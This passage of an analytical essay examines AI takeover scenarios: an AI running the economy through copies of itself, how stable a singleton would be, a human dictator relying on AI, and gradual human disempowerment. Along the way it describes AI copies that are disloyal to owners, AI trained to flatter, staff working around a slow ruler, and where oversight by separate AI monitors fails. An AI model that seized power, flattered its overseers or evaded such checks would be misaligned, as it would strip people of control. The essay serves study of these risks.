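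### A centre made of copies

Hayek pointed out that people on site know things a central office doesn't. An AI that had taken control could use this local knowledge without having to give any control back to those people. It could put a copy of itself in every factory, and each copy could use what it learned there without reporting it to anyone. The copies would need few orders, since they would all have the same goals.

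Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines this inside a company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all those managers, write the strategy for every product and answer every customer. A central version, "mega-Sundar", would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they had learned. In the Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model, the number of units that head office can handle would then depend mostly on how many copies it could afford to run. (Patel is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this.)

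Copies with the same goals would still need to send each other some messages, because each copy knows what the others want but not what they have just done. For example, copies in London and Tokyo could each sell the same turbine. Agreeing on rules in advance would help, but rules work badly in situations nobody expected.

Patel also expects that firms will be able to preserve and share everything that millions of copies have learned, which seems too optimistic. Suppose a million copies each learn one megabyte of new facts a day. A gigabit link could carry the full terabyte to the centre in a little over two hours. But a model with a trillion adjustable values, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only two terabytes, so within two days the new material would be as large as the model. The centre could keep it all in a searchable archive, but it would have to choose what to train into the model,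 and it might choose wrongly.

Copies may also become less alike as they learn different things. A centre could regularly reset them all to one version, as Reddy did with the four training sites, but this would erase any local skill that version lacked. A copy that never received updates would keep its local knowledge but might slowly develop different goals.

Shared faults are probably more dangerous to the centre than drift. If each guard misses one intruder in ten, ten independent guards will all miss only one intruder in ten billion, but ten copies with the same blind spot will all miss one in ten. The centre could avoid this by training each guard differently, but it would then be less sure that they all share its goals.

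Copying doesn't guarantee loyalty, either. Two copies of an AI share a goal if they both want a certain company to succeed, but they are rivals if each wants to be in charge itself. Even copies that are loyal to one another may not be loyal to their owners. Patel predicts that conflicts of interest inside the firm would disappear, but that the conflict between the AI managers and the shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing.

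Patel doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy. Easier internal communication should make firms larger, as Coase's theory implies, but a firm still needs an outside measure of whether its plans succeed, which profits and losses currently provide. A firm that grew too large could lose track of what customers wanted. But if it had already bought or defeated every other firm, this would also waste resources without threatening its position.

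### How long could control last?

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technology let it prevent every internal challenge. But even a regime with only a 1% chance of losing power each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years. At 0.01% a year, that period is about 6,900 years. An AI could avoid the ageing and succession disputes that human rulers face, but a fault shared by all its copies might bring it down suddenly after centuries without trouble.

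Ashby's law implies that a ruler needs as many different responses as there are kinds of challenge. That would be hard in a free society, where millions of people can try new things. A ruler can make it much easier by limiting what people can do, for example by controlling all the large data centres and weapons. These limits also hinder innovation, so a ruler may give up some prosperity for security.

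Bostrom suggested that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised singletons harder to form, since even a very intelligent system might be unable to read well-encrypted messages. A government could ban encryption or control the devices people use, but it would have to enforce these measures everywhere.

Distance might eventually make control harder to keep. Bostrom doesn't count a world government as a singleton if independent colonies are within reach. The centre could send copies of itself to other stars to keep control there, but if one drifted or rebelled, the centre wouldn't find out for at least four years. On Earth, signals are fast enough that distance doesn't protect rebels.

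### A human ruler who relies on AI

The actor who takes control could also be a person with a superintelligence working for them. Such a ruler faces what the political economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler hide bad news and exaggerate their loyalty, so the ruler's power makes it harder to learn the truth. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced a total of 375 million tonnes of grain, which it later revised to about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages based on such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

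AI could partly solve this problem by checking officials' reports, and unlike them it has no family to protect. But a ruler who rewarded an AI for pleasing answers during training might teach it to flatter, as earlier rulers taught their officials.

AI could also free a ruler from needing people's cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have needed humans to staff their security forces, and those humans can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, security forces let about 70,000 people march against the East German government. Robots and AI systems might not hold back. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could seize power if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to help. They were especially concerned about AI systems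 loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about leaders with sole access to the most capable AI.

However, a ruler who no longer depends on people depends on the AI instead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that this could work for long. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) compares the ruler to the human chief executive of a rapidly growing company that runs 50 times as fast as they do. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. During a two-week holiday, almost two years pass at the company. A chief executive who made 60 decisions a day would be making about one per company day.

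In this story, as Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, even loyal staff develop well-meaning ways to work around the boss, because otherwise the company would spend most of its time waiting. Aguirre argues that AI ultimately absorbs power instead of granting it, and concludes that the first developer of a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

The analogy is a good argument that a slow ruler can't manage details, especially when reading speed limits what the ruler can learn, but it is a less convincing argument that a slow ruler must lose all control. Shareholders may meet only once a year and know very little about what managers do, but they can still dismiss the managers because courts and police will enforce the decision. A ruler might similarly use separate AI systems to watch the main ones, or make the main ones stop and wait before any irreversible step.

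Such arrangements work only if the enforcers don't side with the systems they are supposed to restrain. The courts that restrain a company's managers are independent of those managers. A ruler who had replaced every soldier, judge and engineer with copies of one AI would have nobody else to restrain it. Making the AI wait for checks would also slow the ruler down. That might be tolerable after all rivals were defeated, but it would be a serious disadvantage while any remained. So human control through AI seems most fragile in a race, when the ruler has the most reason to stop checking.

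### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no actor took it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. Companies make things that people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and markets would respond more to whoever owned or directed the AI systems.

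States could change in a similar way. Governments that depend on taxes from workers have reason to educate and listen to them, while those funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. People might still vote, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean.

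Each step could look sensible at the time. A company that insists on human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear falling behind one that has handed it to AI. The companies that gain from this can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people become richer but have less and less say, and a worse one, in which people can't afford land, energy or even food because AI systems outbid them.

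Limits on central planning offer little protection against humans losing influence. Even if local knowledge keeps decisions local, AI agents could make them. An economy of millions of competing AI agents might be very decentralised and still leave humans with almost no influence. The many competing AIs Hanson describes would make a singleton less likely, but their competition could speed up this loss.

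Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but say too little about feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements, political conflict or people simply refusing to use AI. Jedlička thinks that society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Even the expectation that very powerful AI is coming might cause upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. (Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that pressure from the economy could undermine attempts to resist through politics.)

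Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But many past movements succeeded because rulers and employers needed the protesters. Strikes work when a factory can't run without its workers, and mutinies matter when a government has no other soldiers. If AI removes that dependence, resistance will have its best chance while people are still needed.
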